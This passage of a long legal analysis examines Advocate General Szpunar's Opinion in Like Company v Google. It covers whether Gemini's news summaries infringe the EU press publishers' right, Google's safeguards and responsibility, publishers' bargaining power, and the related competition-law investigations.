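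To prove systematic reuse, a publisher would need more than a screenshot. It could choose several articles, put the same ordinary questions to the chatbot many times from different accounts, and keep the answers with their dates and the links displayed. The press release gives no percentage of recognisable answers at which reuse becomes systematic. It also seems to require each answer to take enough from an article on its own. If so, the Budapest court's observation that someone could combine fragments from different answers would do very little to help Like Company.

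### New public or specific technical means

Google's main defence against this part of the claim is that the article was already free for everyone to read, so the chatbot did not reach a "new public". The Court developed this idea for links in *Svensson* (2014). A link to a free web page needs no permission because it only points people to a text that the publisher had already offered to all internet users.

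Szpunar considers this argument together with another criterion, under the heading "Whether specific technical means are employed, or a new public is addressed". The case law treats the two criteria as alternatives. In *ITV Broadcasting* (2013), a company streamed free television channels over the internet to people who were already entitled to watch them at home. The Court held that the company needed permission because it used a different technical means from the original broadcast, whether or not it reached a new public.

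The argument that Gemini uses different technical means looks like the weaker one for a news site. The site and Gemini both reach people over the internet, and in *Svensson* the Court saw no difference in technical means between one website and another. A publisher could argue that generating text is different from displaying a page, but *ITV Broadcasting* was about how the programmes were transmitted to viewers.

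The publisher has a better argument about the new public. In *Renckhoff* (2018), a pupil copied a photograph of Córdoba from a travel website into a school presentation, which the school put on its own site. Although the photograph was free to view on the travel site, the Court held that the school had reached a new public, because the photographer had agreed only to its use for visitors to the travel site. A chatbot's answer is more like the school's copy than a link, because people read it in Google's window and may never visit the publisher's site.

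The comparison is imperfect because the Court in *Renckhoff* was also concerned that the photographer had lost control of the photograph, since deleting the original would not remove the school's copy. A chatbot that fetches every page live could not retell an article after the publisher deleted it, although one that used a stored copy could.

Szpunar cannot have accepted free availability as a general defence, whichever criterion he relies on, because he concludes that systematically recognisable answers usually infringe. His Opinion in *Streamz*, as the Court of Justice of the European Union summarises it, supports the same conclusion.

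### When the provider is responsible

A user's prompt starts the process, so the Budapest court asked whether any reproduction is attributable to the chatbot's provider. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the Like Company case, Szpunar would hold the provider responsible if the uses of press publications are inherent in its business model, or if it has not introduced appropriate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. KIberblick describes these measures as the precautions expected of a careful operator.

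This standard is very similar to the one in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), a case about users who uploaded protected videos and files without permission. The Court held that a platform could be responsible if it knew, or should have known, that users were generally doing this and still failed to take the measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator.

The comparison with YouTube is rather generous to Google. YouTube stores files that its users have chosen, while Gemini itself chooses the pages, fetches them and writes the answer. The 2017 ruling in *VCAST* seems closer. VCAST recorded television programmes in the cloud for customers who had selected them. The Court did not treat the recordings simply as the customers' private copies, because the company itself gave customers access to the programmes.

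There is still good reason to consider the provider's precautions, because an LLM's output is partly unpredictable and some users deliberately try to extract an article word for word. If a provider were responsible for every answer that copies an article, it might have to stop answering questions about the news. The case for leniency is much weaker when an ordinary question produces the copy.

What counts as inherent in the business model is less clear. The better reading is that the business model has to involve the infringing uses themselves, as it would for a service that advertised full retellings of newspaper articles. Google designed Gemini to retrieve articles and base answers on them, so in a broad sense it always intends to use press publications. If that were enough, Google would be responsible in every case, whatever countermeasures it took. When a general chatbot sometimes follows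 an article too closely, its provider's responsibility would usually depend on the precautions it took.

KIberblick notes that the Opinion does not say what appropriate measures are, and proposes three candidates: instructing the LLM not to quote, limiting the length of copied passages, and comparing each answer with the original. Instructions are easy to add, but an LLM does not always follow them. A length limit helps against word-for-word copying but not against rewording, as in the tram report. A comparison could catch such rewording only if the software compared structure and detail as well as matching words, and it would make each answer slower and more expensive. Since Szpunar says that paraphrase can infringe, a filter that detects only identical sentences would probably be inadequate.

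Safeguards are likely to matter more for reproduction than for making available. A provider with good safeguards may avoid responsibility for an occasional answer that takes too much from an article. The publisher would then usually have nobody to sue, since the private user is exempt. But if a chatbot systematically retells articles in recognisable form, its provider will find it hard to call the safeguards effective.

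### Two academic views of chatbot answers

Two academic studies of the case differ on how far the law restricts chatbot answers. Bonadio and colleagues, whose study Google funded, argue that a summary falls outside Article 15 if it paraphrases an article and stays within the limits of a very short extract. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues that distributing AI outputs, especially through public interfaces, may trigger the right of communication to the public.

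In his Opinion, Szpunar agrees with Bonadio and colleagues that an answer may repeat the facts and that very small uses need no permission. But their argument covers only some summaries. When Bonadio's co-author Andres Guadamuz tried the dolphin prompt in 2025, Gemini wrote 235 words, which is hard to call very short. For a summary of that length, Google would need to show that it took no protected form of expression, and Szpunar does not accept paraphrase alone as proof.

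The Opinion is closer in principle to *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, because Szpunar accepts that a chatbot can infringe both rights. He also shares the concern raised in the paper about answers that replace the original. But he requires the answers to reuse the form of expression systematically, so a public interface alone is not sufficient.

The practical result may still be closer to what Google wants. If Gemini mostly answers questions about the news with a few sentences of facts and some links, most of those answers would be allowed under Szpunar's test, and publishers would have a claim mainly over long summaries that follow a single article.

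## Whether Like Company's own claim meets the tests

Szpunar ends his analysis with "brief guidance" for the Budapest court that favours Google. According to Rijo, Szpunar finds that the dolphin answer, the only example Like Company produced, does not appear to meet the test for infringement. Szpunar also says in point 238, according to Schrepel, that Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place.

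Either view could defeat the complaint about Gemini's answers. If the dolphin answer used no protected material, there was no infringement. If Google had adequate safeguards, it would usually not be responsible even for an answer that used too much.

The cautious words "appear" and "seems" are necessary because the Budapest court establishes the facts and could disagree with him after comparing the same article and answer. The table applies his tests to the public record.

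| Element | Known facts | Szpunar's view | Missing proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The prompt named the site and described the article | Gemini "presumably" used Like Company's articles | Google's record of the pages Gemini fetched |
| Access | The site is free to read | Technical copies are free unless the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully | Any sign that the site blocked bots at the time |
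| Form of expression | The answer shares basic facts with the article and adds invented ones | The example does not appear to infringe | Phrases, structure or telling details that Gemini took from the article |
| Replacing the article | Like Company says the answer made a visit unnecessary | This counts only if the answer reuses the form of expression | A close retelling that would satisfy a reader |
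| Systematic reuse | Like Company has produced one answer to one prompt | Making available generally requires systematic reuse | Many answers from the period of the claim |
| Google's responsibility | Google's system fetches the pages and writes the answers | Google seems to have appropriate measures in place | What those measures were in 2023 and 2024, and how well they worked |

### Whether Gemini retrieved the article at all

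The word "presumably" comes from the part of the Opinion on whether Questions 1 and 4 are relevant to the lawsuit. A plausible assumption is enough there, because the Court of Justice only needs to know that the questions are not hypothetical. The Budapest court will need evidence if Google disputes the point, and Google has argued that Gemini generates its responses without retrieving the original content.

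The presumption is reasonable for Like Company's articles in general. Google accepts that Gemini collects data through Google Search, and a local news site is an obvious source for questions about Lake Balaton.

Like Company's claim is weaker for the dolphin answer, because the prompt already contained the main facts that the answer shares with the article. Gemini might not have searched, or it might have retrieved only a headline and generated the rest with the LLM.

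*In Like Company v Google, Advocate General Szpunar argues that AI training* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that the Advocate General finds retrieval more plausible than recall from training. ChatGPT wrote the analysis, so it is a poor source for what a long legal text says, although this point fits the structure of the Opinion. The analysis also omits the possibility that Gemini did neither and only built on the prompt.

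Like Company's only example would give its claim almost no support if Gemini did not retrieve the article. In that case, Gemini made no technical copy, and Like Company would have to explain how the answer could have reused a text the system never had.

### A free site has little to gain from the access test

Balatonkornyeke.hu has no paywall, and Like Company agreed to let search engines display its content. Nothing in the published accounts of the case suggests that the site tried to block Google's bots. So under Szpunar's approach, Gemini could probably copy the article internally without permission.

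Like Company could change this by showing that it had blocked the bots or validly opted out before Gemini answered. The obvious evidence would be its old robots.txt file, terms of use and server settings, and public web archives may hold copies of the first two. The company should know whether it had a block in place, and if it had evidence of one, it would probably have relied on it by now to avoid the harder argument about what Gemini's answer took from its content.

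### What the answer took from the article

On the known facts, Szpunar's view of the dolphin answer looks right. The part of the answer that matches the article is a bare fact, and the invented details cannot be part of the article's form of expression because the article did not contain them.

Like Company describes the answer differently. According to Nasz Dziennik's *UE/ Opinia rzecznika TSUE* (2026), a Polish news report on the Opinion, the company complained of an extensive summary containing fragments of its article. Such fragments would strongly support its claim if they were distinctive. Any account of the plan would mention the singer's name, the lake and the animals, but an unusual description or a joke would be hard to explain without copying.

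The Budapest court can check this by comparing the full article with the full answer. Hungarian judges are well placed to do this because the user asked for the summary in Hungarian, and a translation can hide or create similarities in phrasing.

### Whether an inaccurate answer can replace the article

The invented details help Google only because they leave so little of the answer that could have come from the article.

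It is harder to say whether a wrong answer can make the original unnecessary. Nasz Dziennik reports that Like Company argues the text was so exhaustive that the user no longer had to visit its site, and that it lost traffic and advertising revenue as a result. Google could reply that someone who has read about a pool that the article does not mention still needs the article to find out what it reported. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes the test as whether the user still needs to access the original, so the wording gives this reply some support.

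But the user does not know the details are wrong. An answer that gives a pool's length, width and depth looks thorough, and most people would have no reason to check it. The publisher loses the same visit and advertising revenue as it would after an accurate answer. Since the right exists to protect the publisher's investment, a court should ask whether the answer would satisfy an ordinary reader who trusted it.

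The opposite rule would also have a strange result, because it would give providers of less reliable chatbots a better defence. A chatbot that retold an article closely would infringe, but it might not if it added false measurements to the same retelling.

The dolphin example still fails, because an answer must replace the article by reusing its form of expression. If the invented details replaced the article at all, they did so without reusing its expression. Like Company may have lost a reader to a false story, but the press publishers' right does not cover that commercial harm.

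The answer could also have harmed the site's reputation, because the user asked what balatonkornyeke.hu had published and might have concluded that it had reported criticism and measurements it never published. Article 15 gives publishers no claim for that harm either.

### One answer and a claim of continuous use

A single answer can be a reproduction, but it provides almost no evidence of whether Gemini systematically retold Like Company's articles. The company alleges continuous use, and at the hearing it extended the allegation to Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Digital Policy Alert. Naming more products does not supply the missing evidence. Google launched AI Mode only in 2025, so nothing AI Mode displayed could prove infringement between June 2023 and May 2024.

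New tests of Gemini have the same problem, though they could support a new lawsuit if they showed that today's chatbot follows articles closely.

### How far point 238 helps Google

Szpunar's remark about Google's measures is the less convincing part of the guidance. He does not explain what appropriate measures are, so it is hard to tell why Google's seem sufficient.

The Budapest court should also ask what safeguards Google had when Gemini produced the dolphin answer. The lawsuit concerns the first year or so of a new product, and safeguards that Google added in 2025 would not show that it was careful in 2023.

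The remark still has a sensible basis, because if the only disputed answer does not infringe, nobody has shown that Google's safeguards failed. But one answer is a very small test, and the result could have been the same without any safeguards, since an LLM that invents most of a summary is unlikely to copy much.

A court could fairly expect Google to describe its measures and give some evidence of their effect before accepting that they were adequate.

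### Three variants of the dolphin answer

Small changes to the facts would change the result. The following variants are hypothetical, and each assumes that the Court adopts Szpunar's tests.

### Variant A: an accurate summary in fresh words

Suppose Gemini had written that Kozsó hopes to keep freshwater dolphins in an aquarium beside Lake Balaton and has had this dream for more than 20 years. That answer would contain no errors, add nothing to the article and use none of its phrasing.

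Like Company would lose a claim over an accurate answer, because the answer would contain only facts, even though it would tell most people all they want to know about the plan. The greater harm to the publisher would not make the answer any less lawful. An accurate answer would probably replace more visits than the real one did, because nobody would later discover an error and go looking for the original.

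Bonadio and colleagues would also allow this summary if it counted as a very short extract. Under Szpunar's test, a purely factual summary could be as long as 200 words.

### Variant B: a close retelling in the article's own order and phrasing

Suppose Gemini had produced a 400-word version of the 579-word article that followed the same order, kept many of the same phrases and included the same asides about the singer's stay in hospital, his American prison sentence and his fine for stealing electricity.

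This answer would probably be a reproduction. Another journalist writing about dolphins might mention one of those asides, but probably wouldn't choose all of them and present them the same way. A reader would also have little reason to open the original.

Like Company might still have difficulty if its article was itself a summary of other people's reporting, as one scholar thought. Google could then argue that the recognisable phrasing came from an interview or another newspaper, and the Budapest court would have to work out what balatonkornyeke.hu had contributed.

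The other problem is whether Google is responsible for the answer. The prompt was an ordinary request for a summary, with no attempt to trick the chatbot, so a close retelling would suggest that Google's safeguards were poor. But if Google could show that such answers were rare and that it took credible steps to prevent them, it might avoid responsibility for this one. Like Company would need more examples of such answers to counter that defence, and it would need them anyway to show that Gemini made the article available to the public.

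### Variant C: the same answer drawn from a site that blocks bots

In the last variant, Gemini gives exactly the answer it actually gave, including the imaginary pool, but the site's server refuses to send pages to Google's bots and Gemini bypasses the block to obtain the article.

If Google's own software bypassed the block, Like Company would have a good claim, because the unlawful access makes the technical copy an infringement whatever the answer contains. Google's defence about safeguards would also be weak, because no user would have caused the bypass by asking for a summary.

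It would be harder to prove. If the block had kept the chatbot out, one would expect an answer with invented details, and Gemini might also have found the story on another website.

The legal position would also be less certain if the site had only a robots.txt file, because it is unclear whether ignoring that file counts as unlawful access.

### Evidence that could still help Like Company

The complaint may well be better than the example suggests, and the Budapest court made its reference early enough that Like Company may still have a chance to add to its evidence. The most useful material would be:

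- Google's record of the dolphin conversation, with its date, the version of the model, the pages Gemini fetched and the text that the system placed in the LLM's input. This could settle whether retrieval took place.
- Other answers that people saved between June 2023 and May 2024, together with the prompts and dates. Ordinary questions would be more persuasive than requests that named a particular article.
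- A comparison of each answer with the full article and with other reports of the same story. It would help to separate Like Company's form of expression from facts and phrases that were already in circulation.
- The site's server logs, robots.txt file and terms of use from the time, in case they show a block or an opt-out.
- Google's documents about its safeguards during the period, including any tests of how often Gemini repeated or closely retold news articles.

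Google holds the first and last of these. Like Company has a stronger basis for requesting them than for requesting training records, because it has an answer about one of its articles and Google's statement that Gemini collects data through Search. The Budapest court would have to decide whether that is enough for an order. Google may have deleted the conversation by now.

Traffic figures that recorded a fall in visits would support Like Company's account of its losses, but they would not show that Gemini had reused any article's form of expression.

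### What the Budapest court must decide

Once the Court of Justice has ruled, the Budapest court will have to apply the ruling to evidence that is still very thin. It must first decide whether Like Company's sites are press publications and which uses the claim covers. It can then decide whether Gemini retrieved the articles, how it got access to them, what its answers took from them and whether Google is responsible.

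The court can dismiss the complaint about answers without examining Google's safeguards if it agrees with Szpunar about the dolphin answer, finds that the site was open to bots and receives no better example. The complaint about training would remain, along with its difficulties of proof and territory.

The judgment could also change which facts matter. If the Court held that every technical copy needs permission, the main dispute in Budapest would be whether Gemini fetched the article, and Google might lose even if Gemini's answer took nothing from it. If the Court limited the right to copied wording, Like Company would have to find sentences from its articles in Gemini's answers. If the Court adopted Szpunar's tests but left out his guidance, the Hungarian judges would apply the same law but have more freedom in how they judged the example.

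The article's age limits what Like Company could gain. The press publishers' right in the dolphin article, published in July 2023, expired at the end of 2025, more than two months before the hearing in Luxembourg. Gemini could repeat the whole article today without infringing that right, although doing so might still infringe any copyright in the text.

The same will soon be true of every article in the case. The claim covers uses up to 31 May 2024, so the newest articles it could concern are from 2024, and their protection ends on 31 December 2026. A judgment in 2027 would come too late to order Google to stop using any of them. Like Company would need newer articles, and evidence about newer answers, to justify an order for the future.

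An infringement that took place while the right was in force remains an infringement after the right expires. The Budapest court could still make the finding Like Company requests, and the company could seek compensation for past uses. Under the EU's 2004 enforcement directive, a court can base damages on the publisher's losses or, in suitable cases, on what a licence would have cost.

Either amount would probably be small for one article on a regional site. At the banner prices Like Company listed for another of its portals, even 10,000 lost visits would cost it about 26,500 forints, or less than €100. A finding of infringement would be worth much more to the company as a precedent than in damages.

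### Press accounts of who won

Szpunar thinks that Like Company's example fails, but most headlines on his Opinion gave the impression that the publisher had won. Reuters called it a "setback for Google", and Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* presented it as a warning to developers to stop their systems from reproducing news articles. AFP's *Google Gemini May Break Press Copyright Rules* (2026) was more cautious but also put the possible infringement first.

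The headlines are defensible as descriptions of the legal rules he proposes, which Google would also face in disputes with much larger publishers.

They are misleading as predictions about this lawsuit, as is Reuters's statement that a ruling against Google "could throw a lifeline to online media such as Like Company". Like Company could receive nothing even if the Court adopted every rule that Szpunar proposes.

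The Court's press release on the Opinion may explain some of the difference. It opens with the finding that chatbots can infringe publishers' rights, and it does not mention the guidance on the dolphin answer or Google's measures. It adds that the national court must decide the dispute, but a journalist working from the release could not have known which side the Advocate General expected to win.

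*CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries* (McDermott, 2026) fits the Opinion better as a headline because it names no winner. Rijo went further and asked, just below the headline, whether Like Company's own claim would meet the tests.

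## Whether a free news site can refuse or charge for the use

Like Company would gain little money from winning this lawsuit. A rule that let it refuse to let chatbots use its articles could be worth more, because it could then ask for a fee. Szpunar argues near the end of the Opinion that his reading of Article 15 strikes a fair balance between the rights and interests involved. His argument depends on publishers being able to bargain with companies such as Google.

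### A strong bargaining position

On Szpunar's reading, publishers can put pressure on a chatbot provider by blocking scraping with technical measures and by suing if its answers recognisably reuse their articles. Szpunar writes in point 235, which Schrepel quotes, that this "leaves those publishers in a strong bargaining position vis-à-vis chatbot providers". He reasons that chatbots need press publications to answer questions about the news accurately.

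He is right that chatbots need them. The result of last night's election isn't in a model's training data, so a chatbot has to get it from someone's reporting. Chatbot providers may well pay a newspaper that breaks important stories behind a secure paywall.

The threat of a lawsuit gives publishers less power than the Opinion implies, because the answer test lets chatbots report facts for free. A provider that wants to avoid claims can make its chatbot's answers shorter and plainer instead of buying a licence. It would need a licence only for close retellings or for articles behind a block. Users probably don't want a close retelling for most news questions.

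Blocking is therefore the more important of the two, and Schrepel's criticism concerns whether publishers can afford to do it.

### Schrepel's audit

Schrepel, who writes about competition law, went through the Opinion's 239 points and recorded each one in which Szpunar, speaking for himself, makes a claim about how the market works, such as what licensing brings in, whether AI answers replace articles or how well technical safeguards work. A second coder, who had not seen the first list, then reread all the points using a wider definition of such claims, and the two lists were reconciled.

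The result was 34 points, 18 of which cite no source. The other 16 cite legal scholarship, earlier Opinions, American court rulings, studies by the European Parliament and the EU's intellectual property office, press reports and company blogs. None cites a competition authority, although the French, German, Spanish and British authorities and the European Commission have all examined Google's dealings with publishers since 2020.

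The numbers depend partly on what the coders counted as a claim about the market. Schrepel's objection to point 235 is more serious because it does not depend on the count.

The objection uses the economic idea of an outside option, which is what each side can do if no deal is reached. A publisher that blocks Google's bots may lose the search traffic it depends on, whereas a chatbot can usually replace one publisher's articles with another's. Schrepel points out that Szpunar relies on the risk to a site's search display when he rejects implied consent in point 227, but does not apply it to bargaining in point 235.

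This criticism of point 235 is convincing for Google but less so for an AI company without a search engine, because a publisher can block that company's bots without losing search traffic. The company can still turn to other sources, however.

Schrepel also objects that Szpunar first decides what the right covers and then describes the resulting market, whereas competition economics starts with each side's alternatives. This objection seems weaker, because a court has to interpret Article 15 from its wording and purpose, and the same interpretation must apply to publishers with very different market power.

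Szpunar's tests could therefore be correct even if point 235 is wrong, but they would then favour chatbot providers more than he thinks. Like Company could use this to argue for a stricter rule, for example that every technical copy needs permission. Google could reply that a stricter rule would also bind small AI companies that have no power over publishers, and that any problem with its position in search is a matter for competition law.

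### Evidence for and against publishers' bargaining power

Brookings' *Same gatekeepers new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* takes a view closer to Szpunar's. It argues that publishers have more bargaining power than they tend to use, because AI systems need a continuous supply of good human writing to remain useful and would get worse if publishers went out of business.

That is true of the press as a whole, but it doesn't help one publisher much. If a single regional site withdraws, a chatbot loses almost nothing. Publishers would have to withdraw together, or license their articles through a joint organisation, for the threat to matter. Each would also be tempted to stay in while its rivals left.

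Experience with the press publishers' right and its national predecessors supports Schrepel's view. According to *The Media Pluralism Paradox*, an article on the Wolters Kluwer copyright blog, Google responded to an earlier German law by requiring publishers to license snippets (the short extracts under search results) for free. In Spain, it closed Google News. When France adopted Article 15, Google avoided paying by showing previews only for publishers that opted in, and it negotiated only after facing competition measures.

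The comparison with chatbots is imperfect. Publishers gave in over snippets largely because snippets brought them readers. An AI answer may bring far fewer readers, so a publisher loses less by refusing to appear in it, if it can refuse without disappearing from the ordinary search results.

### How Google and publishers responded to the Opinion

A Google spokesperson quoted by Reuters welcomed the part of the Opinion on training and called the text and data mining exceptions "vital for Europe's competitiveness and AI development". The spokesperson said that Gemini learns linguistic patterns to create original outputs. The spokesperson also said that Google's "extensive publisher controls" give rightsholders a clear choice, but the choice is clear only if publishers know what they will lose by refusing.

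Angela Mills Wade, executive director of the European Publishers Council, a trade association, told Reuters that publishers should not have to choose between search visibility and protecting their rights, and that Google should not use its control over access to audiences to obtain content for its AI services. The council has its own complaint against Google before the European Commission, so its position is unsurprising. But it is in effect saying that the strong bargaining position in point 235 does not exist yet.

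### What a free site could do

A site like balatonkornyeke.hu earns money only when people visit, so its choices depend on where its visitors come from. Suppose it has 100,000 visits a month, 60,000 of them from Google Search. At the banner prices Like Company listed for another of its portals, a visit might earn 2.65 forints, so the visits from Google would bring in 159,000 forints a month.

Suppose AI answers replace one in five of those visits. The site loses 31,800 forints, or less than €100. If it blocks Google's bots and disappears from Google Search, it loses all 159,000. The visit figures are invented, but other figures would give the same result, because AI answers cannot take more of a site's search traffic than it would lose by leaving Google Search. Google would therefore have little reason to believe a threat to leave.

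The calculation also shows why a separate licence would be impractical, because even if Google agreed to cover the entire loss, the fee would barely cover the cost of having a lawyer review the contract.

A paywall would give the site a clearer right to refuse, but it would turn away the readers that advertisers pay for. Few people would subscribe to a local site for news they could get elsewhere.

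Exclusive stories would improve the site's position somewhat. If nobody else had reported Kozsó's plans, Gemini would have no other source. But few people ask about dolphins in Lake Balaton, so Google would lose little by answering badly. Gemini could also use another site once that site repeated the facts.

In June 2026, Google introduced an opt-out from its AI search features that does not affect ordinary search rankings, according to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026). Google announced it on the same day that the UK ordered it to offer one. If the opt-out works as described, Schrepel's objection no longer applies in its simplest form to AI answers in Google Search, because a publisher can refuse without losing its ordinary ranking.

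A publisher that can opt out may still not have much to sell. An AI answer can appear above the search results whether or not its site contributes to it. If the site opts out, it loses its link in the answer, and people who are satisfied with the answer still don't scroll down to its ordinary link. In the example above, the site might get back very few of its 12,000 lost visits unless most of its rivals opted out too.

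### What the Court has decided about payment

Some member states have tried to strengthen publishers' position by regulating negotiations. Italy lets its communications authority, AGCOM, set "fair compensation" if a publisher and an online service cannot agree on a price. The Court of Justice ruled on this system on 12 May 2026 in Case C-797/23, *Meta Platforms Ireland*.

Rosati (2026) explains in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law* that the judgment allows such a system on two main conditions. The first is that publishers keep the power to prohibit the use of their articles. Under paragraph 62, a member state cannot replace this power with "a mere right to compensation". The second is that the service uses press publications or intends to; otherwise it owes publishers nothing.

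The second condition also applies to the other duties in the Italian law. One of them forbids a service from reducing a publisher's visibility in search results during negotiations. This duty addresses much the same concern as Schrepel's objection, but only for that period.

In *EPC Welcomes Landmark CJEU Ruling Protecting Publishers' Rights Against Tech Giants* (2026), the European Publishers Council wrote that the Court had agreed with AGCOM that Meta should compensate publishers for using snippets. This overstates the ruling, because the Court left it to the Italian court to decide whether the national law can be interpreted consistently with the two conditions. Rosati thinks early comments calling the judgment a victory for the media over large technology companies may be wrong.

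Szpunar had also advised the Court in that case. According to the CJEU's press release *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-797/23* (2025), he accepted that member states may adopt measures to make publishers' rights effective as long as they respect freedom of contract. The release also describes a drastic fall in publishers' revenue. Publishers would need such measures less if they already had a strong bargaining position. But that case concerned online platforms in general, and he may think that chatbots depend more on the press.

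He returned to the subject in his *Streamz* Opinion (Case C-663/24) on 19 November 2026. Subsidiaries of Google and Meta, among others, had challenged a Belgian law of 2022 that provides for negotiations between publishers and online services. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he considers that an administrative authority may supervise the negotiations. He also considers that a member state may require services to hand over information, but only what is needed to work out a fee, and that publishers must keep it confidential.

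Szpunar says a publisher must still be able to refuse the use of its articles or allow it for free, and both parties must remain free not to sign a contract. His Opinion does not bind the Court either, but it follows the May judgment closely on these points.

These rules would help a small site mainly by lowering the cost of negotiating and giving it information that only Google has, but they would not make Google need the site's articles. Like Company would also need a similar procedure in Hungary. Article 15 itself contains no duty to bargain, as *The Media Pluralism Paradox* stresses.

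The Like Company judgment could affect how far such national schemes reach. If the Court accepts that retrieval is an online use, a chatbot provider can no longer avoid these schemes by arguing that it does not use press publications. But under Szpunar's tests, Gemini can usually copy an open page internally and report its facts without permission. A publisher probably could not charge for a use it has no right to prohibit, so a compensation scheme might cover only close retellings of articles.

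### Hoffmann's case for using competition law

Before the Opinion was issued, Jörg Hoffmann argued that the referral could not resolve every problem between AI companies and the press. In *Technological Determination of AI-Relevant Press and Copyright Law* (2025), a research paper for the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, he says that questions about media plurality and the protection of human creativity would remain, and that these need a fresh assessment under antitrust law, unlike in an earlier German dispute involving VG Media, an organisation that managed publishers' rights.

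Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. A competition authority applying it looks at how a powerful company treats those who depend on it, while a court applying Article 15 compares an article with an answer. The authority could therefore object if Google made publishers supply material for AI answers as a condition of appearing in its search engine, even if every answer contained only facts.

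This suits a free site better than Szpunar's tests, because the site's main problem is that it cannot afford to refuse. Schrepel notes that the Opinion mentions neither Article 102 nor the Commission's investigation into the same kind of conduct. The Budapest court did not ask about competition law, but Szpunar could still have used the evidence from competition cases before calling publishers' position strong.

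### The Commission's investigation

The Commission opened that investigation, case AT.40983, on 9 December 2025. According to its announcement, *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, the investigation will examine how far Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode rely on publishers' content without appropriate compensation, and whether publishers can refuse without losing access to Google Search, on which many depend for traffic. A separate part concerns the use of YouTube videos to train AI models.

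The European Publishers Council added to the case in February 2026 with a formal complaint alleging that Google abuses its dominance in search through AI Overviews and AI Mode. In July the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new opt-out, with answers due by 28 August. According to Stanciuc, it asked whether they planned to use the opt-out and what would make them do so. The questions are sensible because low use could mean either that publishers like AI search or that they are afraid to leave it.

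On 29 October, five French publishing organisations announced another complaint, about events since Google launched the features in France on 22 July. Rijo's *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (2026) reports that their public statement contains no traffic figures and that they have not published the complaint. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how strong their evidence is.

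A French press association had also asked the national competition authority in August to make Google pay for AI Overviews, as Stanciuc reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (2026). That request may face a procedural problem, because national authorities lose the power to apply EU competition rules to the same practices once the Commission opens a case.

The Commission had not announced a decision by the end of October and has no legal deadline. It could end the case with binding changes to Google's conduct or a fine of up to 10% of its global annual revenue. A fine would not go to publishers, so a free site would benefit more from new terms for Google's use of its articles.

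*Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes interim measures that the Turkish competition authority announced against Google the day before Szpunar delivered the Opinion. Google must let news publishers decide whether AI may use their content, without affecting their visibility elsewhere on Google. It must also treat them without discrimination and offer terms that reflect the economic value of their content. The announcement gives no deadline or technical method, and the authority has not finished its investigation.

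Opinions differ on whether competition authorities should require Google to pay publishers. *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won't Help*, another Wolters Kluwer post, suggests that authorities could help create a new business model in which Google pays a licence fee. It also lists the drawbacks: publishers could become dependent on Google for funding, earlier attempts to impose fees have failed, and publishers would still not get their readers back.

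The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues in a white paper that competition law cannot guarantee publishers payment whenever AI summaries reduce their traffic. ICLE sees little basis for intervention when Google offers summaries through a standalone service, because such disputes mainly concern copyright and licensing. It sees a stronger case for protecting competition between AI providers.

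The point about standalone services matters for Like Company because its lawsuit centres on the Gemini chatbot, while the Commission's announcement names only AI Overviews and AI Mode. A decision against Google might therefore not affect Gemini's use of news articles. But ICLE's distinction is less clear if the same bots collect pages for both search and Gemini, because a publisher that wants to keep its articles out of the chatbot may still have to risk its search traffic. If the Commission made Google separate the two kinds of collection, publishers could also refuse Gemini's use of their articles, even though the case is formally about search.
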